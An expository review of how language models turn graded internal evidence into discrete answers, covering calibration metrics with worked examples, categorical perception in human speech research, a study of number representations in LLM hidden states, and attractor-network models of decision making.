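# Discrete internal decisions and calibrated confidence in language models

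## Answers, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When someone asks it for the capital of Australia, the reply normally names one city. To be useful, confidence in that answer has to come in degrees rather than as just "sure" or "unsure", because people differ in how bad a mistake would be for them. Someone for whom an error is five times as bad as having to check should check every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If an error is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%.

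Psychology and neuroscience describe two ways a system can turn graded input into an all-or-none outcome. In categorical perception, people tell two stimuli apart more easily when the pair straddles a category boundary, such as the one between the sounds "ba" and "pa", than when two equally different stimuli fall on the same side. In an attractor network, activity moves towards one of several stable states and returns there after a small disturbance. A language model that worked in either way might lose the graded information as it formed an answer. Whether it did would depend on the steps between question and answer, and on what a confidence score measures.

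### From question to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide a transformer's computation into three phases. First the model converts every token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Then a stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

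vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is a hidden state. Every component reads from the stream and writes back to it, so whatever one layer passes to the next has to be in the hidden states.

In the last phase the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

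pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T sharpens the distribution when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

When a question allows only "yes" or "no" and T = 1, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. This probability is 0.51 at d = 0.04 and 0.99 at d = 4.6, but greedy decoding outputs "yes" in both cases. Here d is the decision variable, the internal quantity whose sign or size determines which option the model chooses. If d rises in even steps from −5 to 5, the probability of "yes" stays near 0 at first, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near 1. Output that looks all-or-none can therefore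 come from an internal quantity that changes smoothly.

After the model picks a token, it appends the token, but not its probability, to the input and repeats the computation for the next one. Attention at later positions can still use the hidden states from earlier positions. A model that has just written "yes" can therefore draw on the internal states that preceded the word, and these may differ depending on whether "yes" was slightly or much more probable than the alternatives.

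Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model chooses each token in these steps, as it does in any other text, and a different choice early on can lead to a different conclusion. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe such a model's full response as a reasoning trace, an answer and then a number for the model's confidence. The model generates each part based on what came before.

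### Probes, steering and patching

To learn what hidden states contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from them while the language model stays unchanged. To build a probe for correctness, they collect hidden states from many questions, label each answer right or wrong, fit the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A good score shows that a simple function can extract the property, but not that the model uses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise this limit in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* as "decodability is not causality". The logit lens is a related method that needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, which gives the tokens that this state already favours. It works only to the extent that middle layers encode tokens in the same way as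 the last layer.

Causal claims require an intervention, such as steering, in which researchers replace a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state over prompts that show some trait minus the average over prompts that show its opposite. If behaviour shifts as α grows, the direction influences it, although v may also represent traits other than the intended one.

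Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, researchers first run the model on a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and store the hidden states. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". Then they restore the stored states one at a time, by layer and position, and measure how much of that probability returns. If a large share returns, the restored state carries the missing fact. The method requires a new run for every state tested, and a mixture of two runs may behave in ways that neither would.

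### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (In the psychology of perception, discrimination means telling two stimuli apart.) The three measures most widely used in the literature need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

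Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the N answers into groups of similar confidence. In each group k, with nₖ answers, it takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group right, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gets 24 of the second group right, so accuracy is 0.60 and there is no gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

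ECE can change a lot depending on how answers are grouped. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of grouping. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.5, and 70% of the answers in each half are right. Treating the halves as separate groups gives an ECE of 0.2. Putting all the answers in one group gives zero, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

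Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets won, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = Pr(right answer higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Of the 100 answers above, 69 are right and 31 are wrong, which gives 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. This is poor discrimination, which the ECE of 0.09 does not reflect.

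The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Unlike the other two measures it responds to calibration and discrimination together, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split for confidence that takes a limited set of values:

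Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is larger when the groups' accuracies differ more. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it does not depend on the confidence scores. In the example, reliability is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135, resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. The Brier score is therefore 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220.

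If the same model reports 0.69, its average accuracy, for every answer, there is only one group and its confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE is zero. Every pair of answers ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers to check. A better correction keeps the two groups separate and only lowers 0.9 to 0.75, the accuracy of the answers given that confidence.

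| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.2220 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.2085 |
| 0.69 for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2139 |

The constant score has a better Brier score than the original, because the original loses more through overconfidence than it gains by separating the groups. The repaired version has the best Brier score of the three. Its AUROC is the same as the original's, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the repair doesn't change.

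A model's confidence can warn of errors only if it discriminates, meaning that it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because it warns users of errors. They credit this warning to calibration, but by their own definition, a model with the same accuracy that reports 0.9 for every answer is perfectly calibrated and flags no errors. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes a similar point about rain. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own needs. Discrimination alone is not enough either. A model that reports 0.99 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but an 80% confidence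 threshold would accept all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Overconfidence is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other with a 10% chance. A score of 0.5 for every case is calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, and 0.16 of that comes from giving both kinds the same score. No rule that converts the score into another number can separate the two kinds, because every case has the same score. Separating them requires going back to information that still distinguishes them.

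### Where a confidence score comes from

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, these can be multiplied, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.87. Neither number is defined as the probability that the answer is correct. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing, so a model that splits its probability between them will get a lower score for either one, even if it always gives the same price. The score also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines it as the probability of the answer after a particular preceding text, and researchers may choose a text other than the prompt that produced the answer.

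Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked, in a number or in words such as "fairly sure". Users can see it, and measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. But the report is generated text, so the model picks "90" or "80" the same way it picks any other token. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before any reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, from confidence stated after the answer, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts should state 0.5 beforehand, but might reasonably state far more after a successful attempt.

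A probe uses the model's hidden states to compute a number that the model doesn't output. Researchers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so its accuracy depends on their labels and choice of questions as well as on the model. It measures what an outside reader can recover from the hidden states. The three measures therefore describe different things (a piece of text, a report about an answer, and a trace of correctness in the hidden states), so they can disagree without any of them being faulty.

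### What "categorical" can mean

Calling a model's decision categorical can mean any of three things. The first is that its internal states are discrete, with hidden states that form separate clusters with little between them or move towards a few attractors. The second is that the answer becomes fixed at a definite moment. Commitment is the point after which the model's leading answer no longer changes before the model gives it. Every answer has such a point, even if it comes at the very end, so this claim has content only when the point comes early or the change is abrupt. The third is that graded evidence is lost, so that once the model has its answer, nothing inside it still reflects how strong the evidence for that answer was.

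A model's internal state can be discrete, settle on an answer before the last layer, or lose track of the strength of the evidence, and none of these implies either of the others. A battery gauge with five bars has discrete states, but its reading keeps changing and still shows roughly how much charge is left. In the yes-or-no question, the logit difference d, read at each layer with the logit lens, might pass zero halfway through the layers and stay positive. The answer is then fixed from that point, but d can end at any positive value and its size can still follow the evidence. If d instead drifts at random and keeps changing sign up to the last layer, it forms no clusters and never settles on an answer, but its size is still unrelated to the evidence. Even an all-or-none choice can carry calibrated confidence.

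Anyone claiming that information is lost also has to specify where. Liang and colleagues describe a chain from hidden state to token probabilities to the meaning of the output, in which each stage is computed from the one before and discards something. For instance, the last normalisation step removes the overall length of the final vector, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording. A printed "yes" never preserves the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99, though the hidden states behind it may. So if the final hidden state contained no information about correctness, neither could the token probabilities computed from it, but uninformative token probabilities don't show that the hidden state is uninformative too.

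## Categorical perception in people and in models

The study of categorical perception began with speech. Liberman, Harris, Hoffman and Griffith (1957), in *The discrimination of speech sounds within and across phoneme boundaries*, asked whether listeners can tell two sounds apart more easily when the sounds belong to different phonemes. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another in a language, such as the "b" of "big" and the "d" of "dig".

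### Predicting perception from labels

Liberman and colleagues synthesised 14 syllables running from "be" through "de" to "ge". From one syllable to the next, they changed only the second formant transition, in equal steps. This transition is a brief glide in one of the voice's resonant frequencies at the start of the syllable. In the identification task, listeners heard one syllable at a time and labelled it. In the ABX task, they heard two different syllables, A and B, followed by X, a copy of one of them, and had to say which one it matched. Someone who cannot tell A from B will be right half the time.

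*Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) reproduces the results. Listeners switched quickly from "b" to "d" around the fourth syllable and from "d" to "g" around the ninth or tenth. ABX accuracy peaked near these two boundaries, whether A and B were one, two or three steps apart.

In the strongest version of the theory, listeners perceive nothing but the category, so their labels should be enough to predict their ABX accuracy. Pollack and Pisoni (1971), in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, derive that prediction. They assume that the listener labels each of the three sounds independently, chooses whichever of A and B shares its label with X, and guesses when the labels leave the matter open. If there are two possible labels, and A and B receive the label "b" with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then:

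P(correct) = 0.5 × [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²]

For labelling rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.64) = 0.82. To see why, suppose X is a copy of A. The labels give the right answer with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. A and B receive the same label on 18% of trials, and the listener guesses correctly on half of those, which adds 0.09. For labelling rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives 0.501, which is barely above chance, even if the physical difference between the sounds is just as large.

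Real listeners usually do better than this. Goldstone and Hendrickson conclude that people supplement the category with a richer, more graded record of the sound. They also report that labels predict performance better when listeners have to remember the sounds for longer, which suggests that memory may cause part of the effect.

### The evidence for graded perception

McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, argues that categorical perception is an artifact of the tasks used to test for it and that listeners encode speech largely continuously. In the ABX task, listeners must remember A and B until they hear X. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, explain that the memory of a sound may fade faster than the memory of its label, so a listener may end up comparing labels even after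 hearing the difference between the sounds.

Several experiments support this explanation. In 2003 Schouten and colleagues tested the same sounds with several tasks and found that people were better at telling apart sounds within a category when the task demanded less memory. In the least demanding task they did this well, and their accuracy was unrelated to the category boundary. Longer pauses between sounds made performance more categorical. In a 2009 study of colour, Roberson and colleagues removed the memory demand by showing the colours side by side, and the advantage at the boundary disappeared. Reaction times also show differences that don't appear in people's answers. In 1974 Pisoni and Tash found that listeners took longer to respond to two different sounds from the same category than to two identical sounds.

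*Moving away from deficiency models* describes a 2002 eye-tracking experiment by McMurray and colleagues in which listeners heard words on a continuum from "beach" to "peach" and clicked on the matching picture. The words differed in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of voicing, which is short for "b" and longer for "p". Listeners looked at the peach more when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero, even on trials where they then clicked the beach. Their eye movements therefore reflected how well the sound fitted the word they chose.

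Listeners can also retain detail from within a category after the sound has ended. *Strong evidence for maintenance of gradient representations during language processing* compares formal models of listeners' memory with behavioural data and favours models in which people keep this detail over the course of an utterance. This would let them revise a first interpretation when later words contradict it.

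Identification tasks have a similar weakness, because they force an all-or-none response. A steep curve may mean that the listener hears sharp categories, or hears a graded difference and consistently picks the better-fitting label. A shallow curve may mean that perception is graded, or that the categories are sharp but noise sometimes sends a sound to the wrong one. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* reports that children become both more gradient and more consistent as they get older, although their increasingly steep curves on identification tasks seem to show that their perception becomes more categorical.

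The theory still has defenders. *The discrete perception of continuous speech* proposes that listeners convert a sound into discrete internal states by sampling from categories. If one sound yields "b" on 90% of samples and another on 70%, average responses will differ by degrees even though every sample is either "b" or "p". A listener who took several samples of one word could also give it a graded rating. The paper tests the proposal against continuous alternatives with data from 575 people in three experimental paradigms, and the predictions that distinguish the proposal from those alternatives held. This weakens any inference directly from graded behaviour to graded perception. The proposal seems less able to explain how people distinguish two sounds that they would label "b" every time, since all the samples would be the same.

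*Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes a decades-old compromise in which a continuous auditory mode of perception exists alongside a categorical phonemic one. It also notes that the classic effect is more reliable for consonants than for vowels. The experiments leave little support for the strongest claim, that listeners discard everything but the category, but the weaker claim that categories can influence how easily people tell things apart still stands.

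### Why learning categories should stretch a representation

*Bias to (and away from) the Extreme* (Best and Goldstone, 2019) says that the most popular explanations of how categories influence perception involve perceptual warping, in which stimuli come to seem more like others in their category or less like those outside it. Training can produce such an effect. In a 1994 experiment, Goldstone made 16 squares from four levels of brightness and four sizes, and taught some people to sort them by brightness and others by size. They then judged whether two squares were identical. People had become better at noticing differences along the dimension they had sorted by, especially at the boundary between the categories.

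Neural networks can learn to do this in more than one way. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin built a network that pulls the representation of each item towards the prototype, or most typical example, of its category. A network by Goldstone and colleagues instead moves its detectors towards the boundary. But warping is not the only possible cause of better performance at boundaries. Goldstone and Hendrickson point out that Massaro's fuzzy logical model also predicts it, even though the model assumes completely continuous perceptual information. We therefore can't infer the kind of representation from an accuracy peak at a boundary.

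Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, derive the warping from the demands of classification. They consider a noisy layer of neurons that encodes a stimulus x, followed by a layer that decides its category. With many neurons, the best code for classification minimises:

coding cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how often stimulus x occurs, and F_code and F_cat are Fisher information, which measures how much a probability distribution changes when x changes slightly. F_code is computed from the distribution of the neurons' activity and F_cat from the category probabilities. For two categories, F_cat = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))], where P(x) is the probability of one category and P′(x) is its slope. If P follows the S-shaped logistic curve with steepness k, this simplifies to k²P(1 − P). F_cat is then largest at the category boundary, where P = 0.5,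 and about 25 times smaller where P = 0.99.

To see what minimising the cost does, suppose half the stimuli lie near the boundary, where F_cat is 9, and half lie far from it, where F_cat is 1. The code has a total sensitivity of 10 to divide between the two regions. An even split gives a cost of ½ × (½ × 9/5 + ½ × 1/5) = 0.5. Giving 7.5 to the boundary region and 2.5 to the other lowers the cost to 0.4, the minimum. Accuracy matters more near the boundary because a small error about x can change the category there.

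The formula also relates to how well an observer can tell two stimuli apart, which signal detection theory measures with d′. For an ideal observer and two stimuli a small distance δx apart, d′ equals |δx| × √F_code. In the example, moving from the even split to the better one raises d′ by 22% near the boundary and lowers it by 29% elsewhere. The code becomes coarser within each category but still carries information about where in the category a stimulus lies.

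Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the idea on artificial networks with series of images that gradually turn one category into another. They found that training spreads out the representations near the boundary, and that the effect grows with depth and may be absent in the first hidden layer. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) measures Fisher information along a series running from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. On average over ten networks, training made the Fisher information greater at the boundary. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) extends the theory to stimuli that vary along several dimensions. These networks learned to classify their inputs, so treating the boundary differently was useful for their task. It is less obvious which boundaries should matter in language models, which learn to predict text.

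### How language models represent 9 and 10

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a boundary effect where numbers gain a digit, at 10 and at 100. The study covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Five are instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, and the sixth is the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions. Cacioli gave each model the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the hidden states for each number over four sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers at every layer.

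Two formulas predict these distances. The continuous formula uses the difference between logarithms, |log a − log b|, so pairs with the same ratio are equally far apart. The additive formula adds 1 to this when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the boundary. With natural logarithms, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart in both formulas, while 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart in the continuous formula and 1.11 apart in the additive one. Since two numbers on the same side of the boundary are at most 0.81 apart, the additive formula ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that does not.

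Cacioli scored each formula by rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree and equals 1 when they are identical. The additive formula scored higher in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis (15 to 23 per model). The table gives its average advantage over the continuous formula. Negative numbers mean the continuous formula fitted better.

| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 (control) | Hot/cold | Labels switch near 10? |
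|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | −0.062 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | −0.038 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | −0.027 | Yes, at 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | −0.009 | Yes, at 11–12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 | No |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | −0.069 | Test uninformative |

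The additive formula's advantage at 10 is small because the continuous formula already fits well. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the continuous formula's best correlation is 0.921, against 0.940 for the additive formula. Two other measures show the boundary more clearly. Whether a pair of numbers crosses 10 explains, on average, 5% to 27% of the variance in distance beyond what the logarithmic difference explains. The step from 9 to 10 is 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers.

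The advantage at 100 is roughly 4 to 14 times as large as at 10. Cacioli attributes this to a larger change in the written form. The choice of numbers may also contribute. The test at 100 used values from 70 to 130, which span a much narrower range of logarithms than the 4 to 20 used at 10, leaving less for the continuous formula to explain.

As a control, Cacioli placed an imaginary boundary at 15, where no digit is added, and the continuous formula fitted better in every model. At the control boundary of 150, the additive formula kept a small advantage, which is far below the effect at 100 but, for Llama and Mistral, not far below the effect at 10. The additive formula also had a small advantage, of 0.004 to 0.017, for made-up words after the model had read a list putting them in order, although these words have no digit boundary. Cacioli interprets this as a weak categorical effect, but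 it might equally mean that the method can produce small positive scores without any category. In that case, the results at 100 and the long step from 9 to 10 are better evidence than the smallest numbers in the table.

### Written form or meaning

People divide temperatures into hot and cold, but the digits do not change form at that boundary. Cacioli tested temperatures from −20 to 100°C with a boundary at about 22°C and found no advantage for the additive formula in any model. Cacioli concludes that a change in written form is enough to warp the representation, but that knowing a category was not enough in this case. The second conclusion rests on one vague category, as Cacioli acknowledges. What counts as hot differs between soup and weather. The temperature series also crosses zero and the digit boundary at 10, so it is not a simple counterpart to the number series.

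Llama complicates the explanation based on written form. Most of the models receive "9" and "10" as different numbers of tokens, but Llama receives each as a single token, and the same is true of "99" and "100". Cacioli infers that the change in characters is enough, even when the number of tokens stays the same. But a model receives each token as an index that could have been assigned in any order, without the characters inside it, so Llama must have learned from text that 9 belongs with 8 and 10 with 11. The base version shows the effect too, so it learned this before instruction tuning. For Llama at least, the distinction between a boundary built into the input and one acquired by learning does not hold.

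Cacioli also asked the models to classify the numbers, for example as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's a little later. The instruction-tuned Llama never crossed 50%, while Mistral and Phi stayed near 50% when Cacioli averaged over both orders of the answer options. Cacioli calls the pattern in these three models "structural" categorical perception, meaning that the representation is warped but the model cannot report the category. A strong preference for one answer position obscured Mistral's result, so its failure may reflect the multiple-choice format as much as an inability to classify the numbers.

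### From representation to answer

In people, the defining evidence for categorical perception is how well they tell stimuli apart. Cacioli's test asked which of two numbers was larger, which was too easy for four of the six models. Those four were right at least 99.9% of the time and the other two performed at chance, so neither group could show higher accuracy across the boundary. Cacioli therefore compared the size of the logit difference between the two options. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it averaged 8.39 for pairs that crossed 10 and 7.77 for pairs that did not, with logarithmic distances matched. Five of the six models showed a significant difference in this direction, but one of them, the base Llama, was choosing by position, which makes its result hard to interpret. The differences appeared at larger numerical distances but not at the smallest, where a boundary should help most.

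To test whether the models use the category, Cacioli steered only one of them, the instruction-tuned Llama, along a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5 this changed the logit difference by 0.621, about 70 times as much as a random direction of the same length. At layer 8 the effect was smaller and of the opposite sign, and at layer 16 it was only 0.018. The category boundary is most visible in the middle and later layers, where steering had little influence on the answer. The effect of random directions also fell, from 0.009 at layer 5 to 0.002 at layer 16, so part of the decline is not specific to the category.

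Llama's hidden states put extra distance between 9 and 10, but they still preserve differences among one-digit numbers and among two-digit numbers. If they encoded only whether a number had one digit or two, about half the distances would tie at one value and the rest at another, and their rank correlation with the continuous formula could not exceed about 0.87. The observed maximum is 0.921. The claim that the residual stream has stable regions into which nearby states settle is stronger and needs its own tests, because an uneven representation of the input does not imply it.

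Cacioli's experiment mainly concerns how models represent the numbers they read. It does not show when a model commits to an answer, or whether it does so gradually or suddenly. When the models chose between answers, they were almost always right, but the logit difference behind those choices still varied from pair to pair. To show that the decision itself is discrete, an experiment would need to track the internal state as the choice forms and check whether it returns to the same outcome after being slightly perturbed.

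## How attractor networks reach a decision

Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, presented an influential attractor model of decisions based on an experiment with monkeys. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction of the drift by looking at one of two targets. The share of dots that drift together, called the coherence, sets the strength of the evidence. Meanwhile, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain region that helps to guide eye movements, gradually raise or lower their firing rates depending on which choice the monkey will make. Wang's simulated network could both gather evidence slowly and end in an all-or-none choice.

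### Two competing pools of neurons

Wang's network has two pools of excitatory neurons, one for leftward and one for rightward motion. Neurons in the same pool excite each other strongly enough to keep firing after the dots disappear. Both pools also excite a shared set of inhibitory neurons, which suppress both pools. When one pool becomes more active than the other, it therefore reinforces its own activity and suppresses the other pool.

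When 6.4% of the dots move left, at one of Wang's settings, the left pool receives an average input of about 42.6 spikes per second and the right pool 37.4. With evidence this weak, the two pools fire at similar rates at first. Then the gap between them widens until one pool fires at about 20 spikes per second and the other at about 3. The network has two such states, one with the left pool firing faster and one with the right, and both are attractors.

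The feedback has to be slow, because a network with only fast synapses latches onto a choice almost at once. Wang's model relies on NMDA receptors, whose effect on a neuron takes about 100 milliseconds to fade. Self-excitation extends this time. In a simplified version with synaptic time constant τ and self-excitation w, where w is below 1, the network integrates evidence over a time of about

τ / (1 − w)

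With τ = 100 milliseconds and w = 0.95, this is 2 seconds. Too much excitation, however, shortens integration. When Wang strengthened the connections within each pool by about 6%, the full network integrated evidence for half as long, and its accuracy at 6.4% coherence fell from 72% to 60%.

### The same decision in one equation

A single equation reproduces the main features of this competition:

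dx/dt = x − x³ + I

The decision variable x is positive for left and negative for right, and I is the evidence, with the same sign convention. The term x acts like self-excitation and drives the state away from zero, while −x³ keeps the state from growing without limit. The state stops moving wherever the right-hand side of the equation is zero.

With no evidence (I = 0), the rate of change is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.1 the rate is 0.099, so the state moves up towards 1. At x = 1.1 the rate is −0.231, so it moves back towards 1. The points at 1 and −1 are stable, and the point at 0 is unstable. The system behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill, so the equation is called a double well. The bottoms of the valleys are the attractors, and each one's basin is the ground on its side of the hilltop.

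Evidence tilts the landscape. With I = 0.2, the stable states are at about 1.09 and −0.88, and the hilltop moves to −0.21, so a ball that starts at zero rolls into the "left" valley without any help from noise. The other valley still exists, but it is shallower and has a smaller basin. It disappears when I exceeds 0.385, because the lowest value of x − x³ for negative x is −0.385, and the rate of change is then positive for all negative x. Every starting state then leads to "left".

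### What happens to the strength of the evidence

Tripling the evidence from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the positive end state only from 1.05 to 1.13. When the evidence is removed, x returns to exactly 1 in both cases, so it no longer shows which evidence was stronger. Wang's full network behaves similarly. During the delay after the dots disappear, the winning pool's firing rate does not depend on coherence. In a simplified version of the network from *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (Wong and Wang, 2006), however, firing still varied slightly with coherence during the first half-second of the delay, so the loss is not immediate.

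A settled choice also resists contrary evidence. Suppose x has reached 1 and the evidence changes to −0.2. The positive valley moves to 0.88, and x stays in it. If x had started at zero, the same evidence would have carried it to −1.09. If the evidence changes to −0.4 instead, the positive valley disappears and x crosses to the negative side. When the evidence is then removed, x settles at −1. This dependence of the state on earlier inputs is called hysteresis.

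Wang tested this by reversing the direction of weak motion partway through a trial. At 6.4% coherence, the network chose the initial direction on 72% of trials without a reversal and on 28% with a reversal at the start. The figure rose steadily as the reversal came later, and after about 700 milliseconds reversing the weak motion made no difference. But a reversal to much stronger motion after one second always overturned the choice if the new coherence was above 70% to 80%, although the switch took several seconds.

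When the evidence is weak, noise largely determines the choice. With I = 0.2, noise has to push the ball from zero past −0.21 to produce an error, but with I = 0.02 it only has to push the ball past −0.02. At zero coherence, Wang's network chose each direction about equally often. It still did when Wang removed all randomness from the stimulus, because most of the noise came from background activity inside the simulated brain.

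Noise can overturn a choice after the evidence has ended. In simulations by Wei and Wang (2015, *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system*), a related network sometimes changed its choice during the delay when confidence was low. They computed confidence from the difference in firing between the pools.

### From 2,000 neurons to two variables

Wong and Wang derived their simplified model from Wang's, which has 2,000 neurons. They first replaced each population with its average activity, leaving 11 variables. They then assumed that everything faster than the NMDA synapses adjusts immediately, which left only two, S₁ and S₂. Each describes how active the NMDA synapses of one pool are, on a scale from 0 to 1:

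dS₁/dt = −S₁/τ + (1 − S₁) γ r₁

Synaptic activity S₁ decays with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds and rises with the pool's firing rate r₁. The constant γ is 0.641. r₁ increases with S₁ and with evidence for the first option, and decreases with S₂. The equation for S₂ has the same form.

Before the dots appear, this model has three attractors: a resting state in which both pools fire slowly, and one state for each choice. The stimulus removes the resting state and creates a saddle point, which attracts the network's activity along some directions and repels it along others. A boundary through the saddle separates the basins of the two choices. As coherence rises, the basin of the correct choice grows, and at about 70% the attractor for the wrong choice disappears. This explains why Wang's network always reversed when the contrary motion was strong enough.

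The saddle also explains why difficult decisions are slow. The state barely moves near the saddle, and the time it takes to leave grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the initial distance from the saddle. In the double well, starting ten times closer to the hilltop adds about 2.3 units of time. On error trials, noise has to carry the state across the boundary, often near the saddle, so the model, like monkeys, takes longer to reach a wrong answer than a right one.

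An attractor network can make an all-or-none choice without being able to retain it after the input ends. For a narrow range of connection strengths, Wong and Wang's network settled on one option while the dots were visible but returned to rest once they disappeared, because the attractor for that option existed only while the input lasted.

### Accumulating evidence to a bound

In drift-diffusion, the standard alternative in psychology, the decision variable is a running total of the evidence for left minus the evidence for right, plus noise. It has no valleys. The first bound it reaches, upper or lower, determines the choice, and later evidence has no effect.

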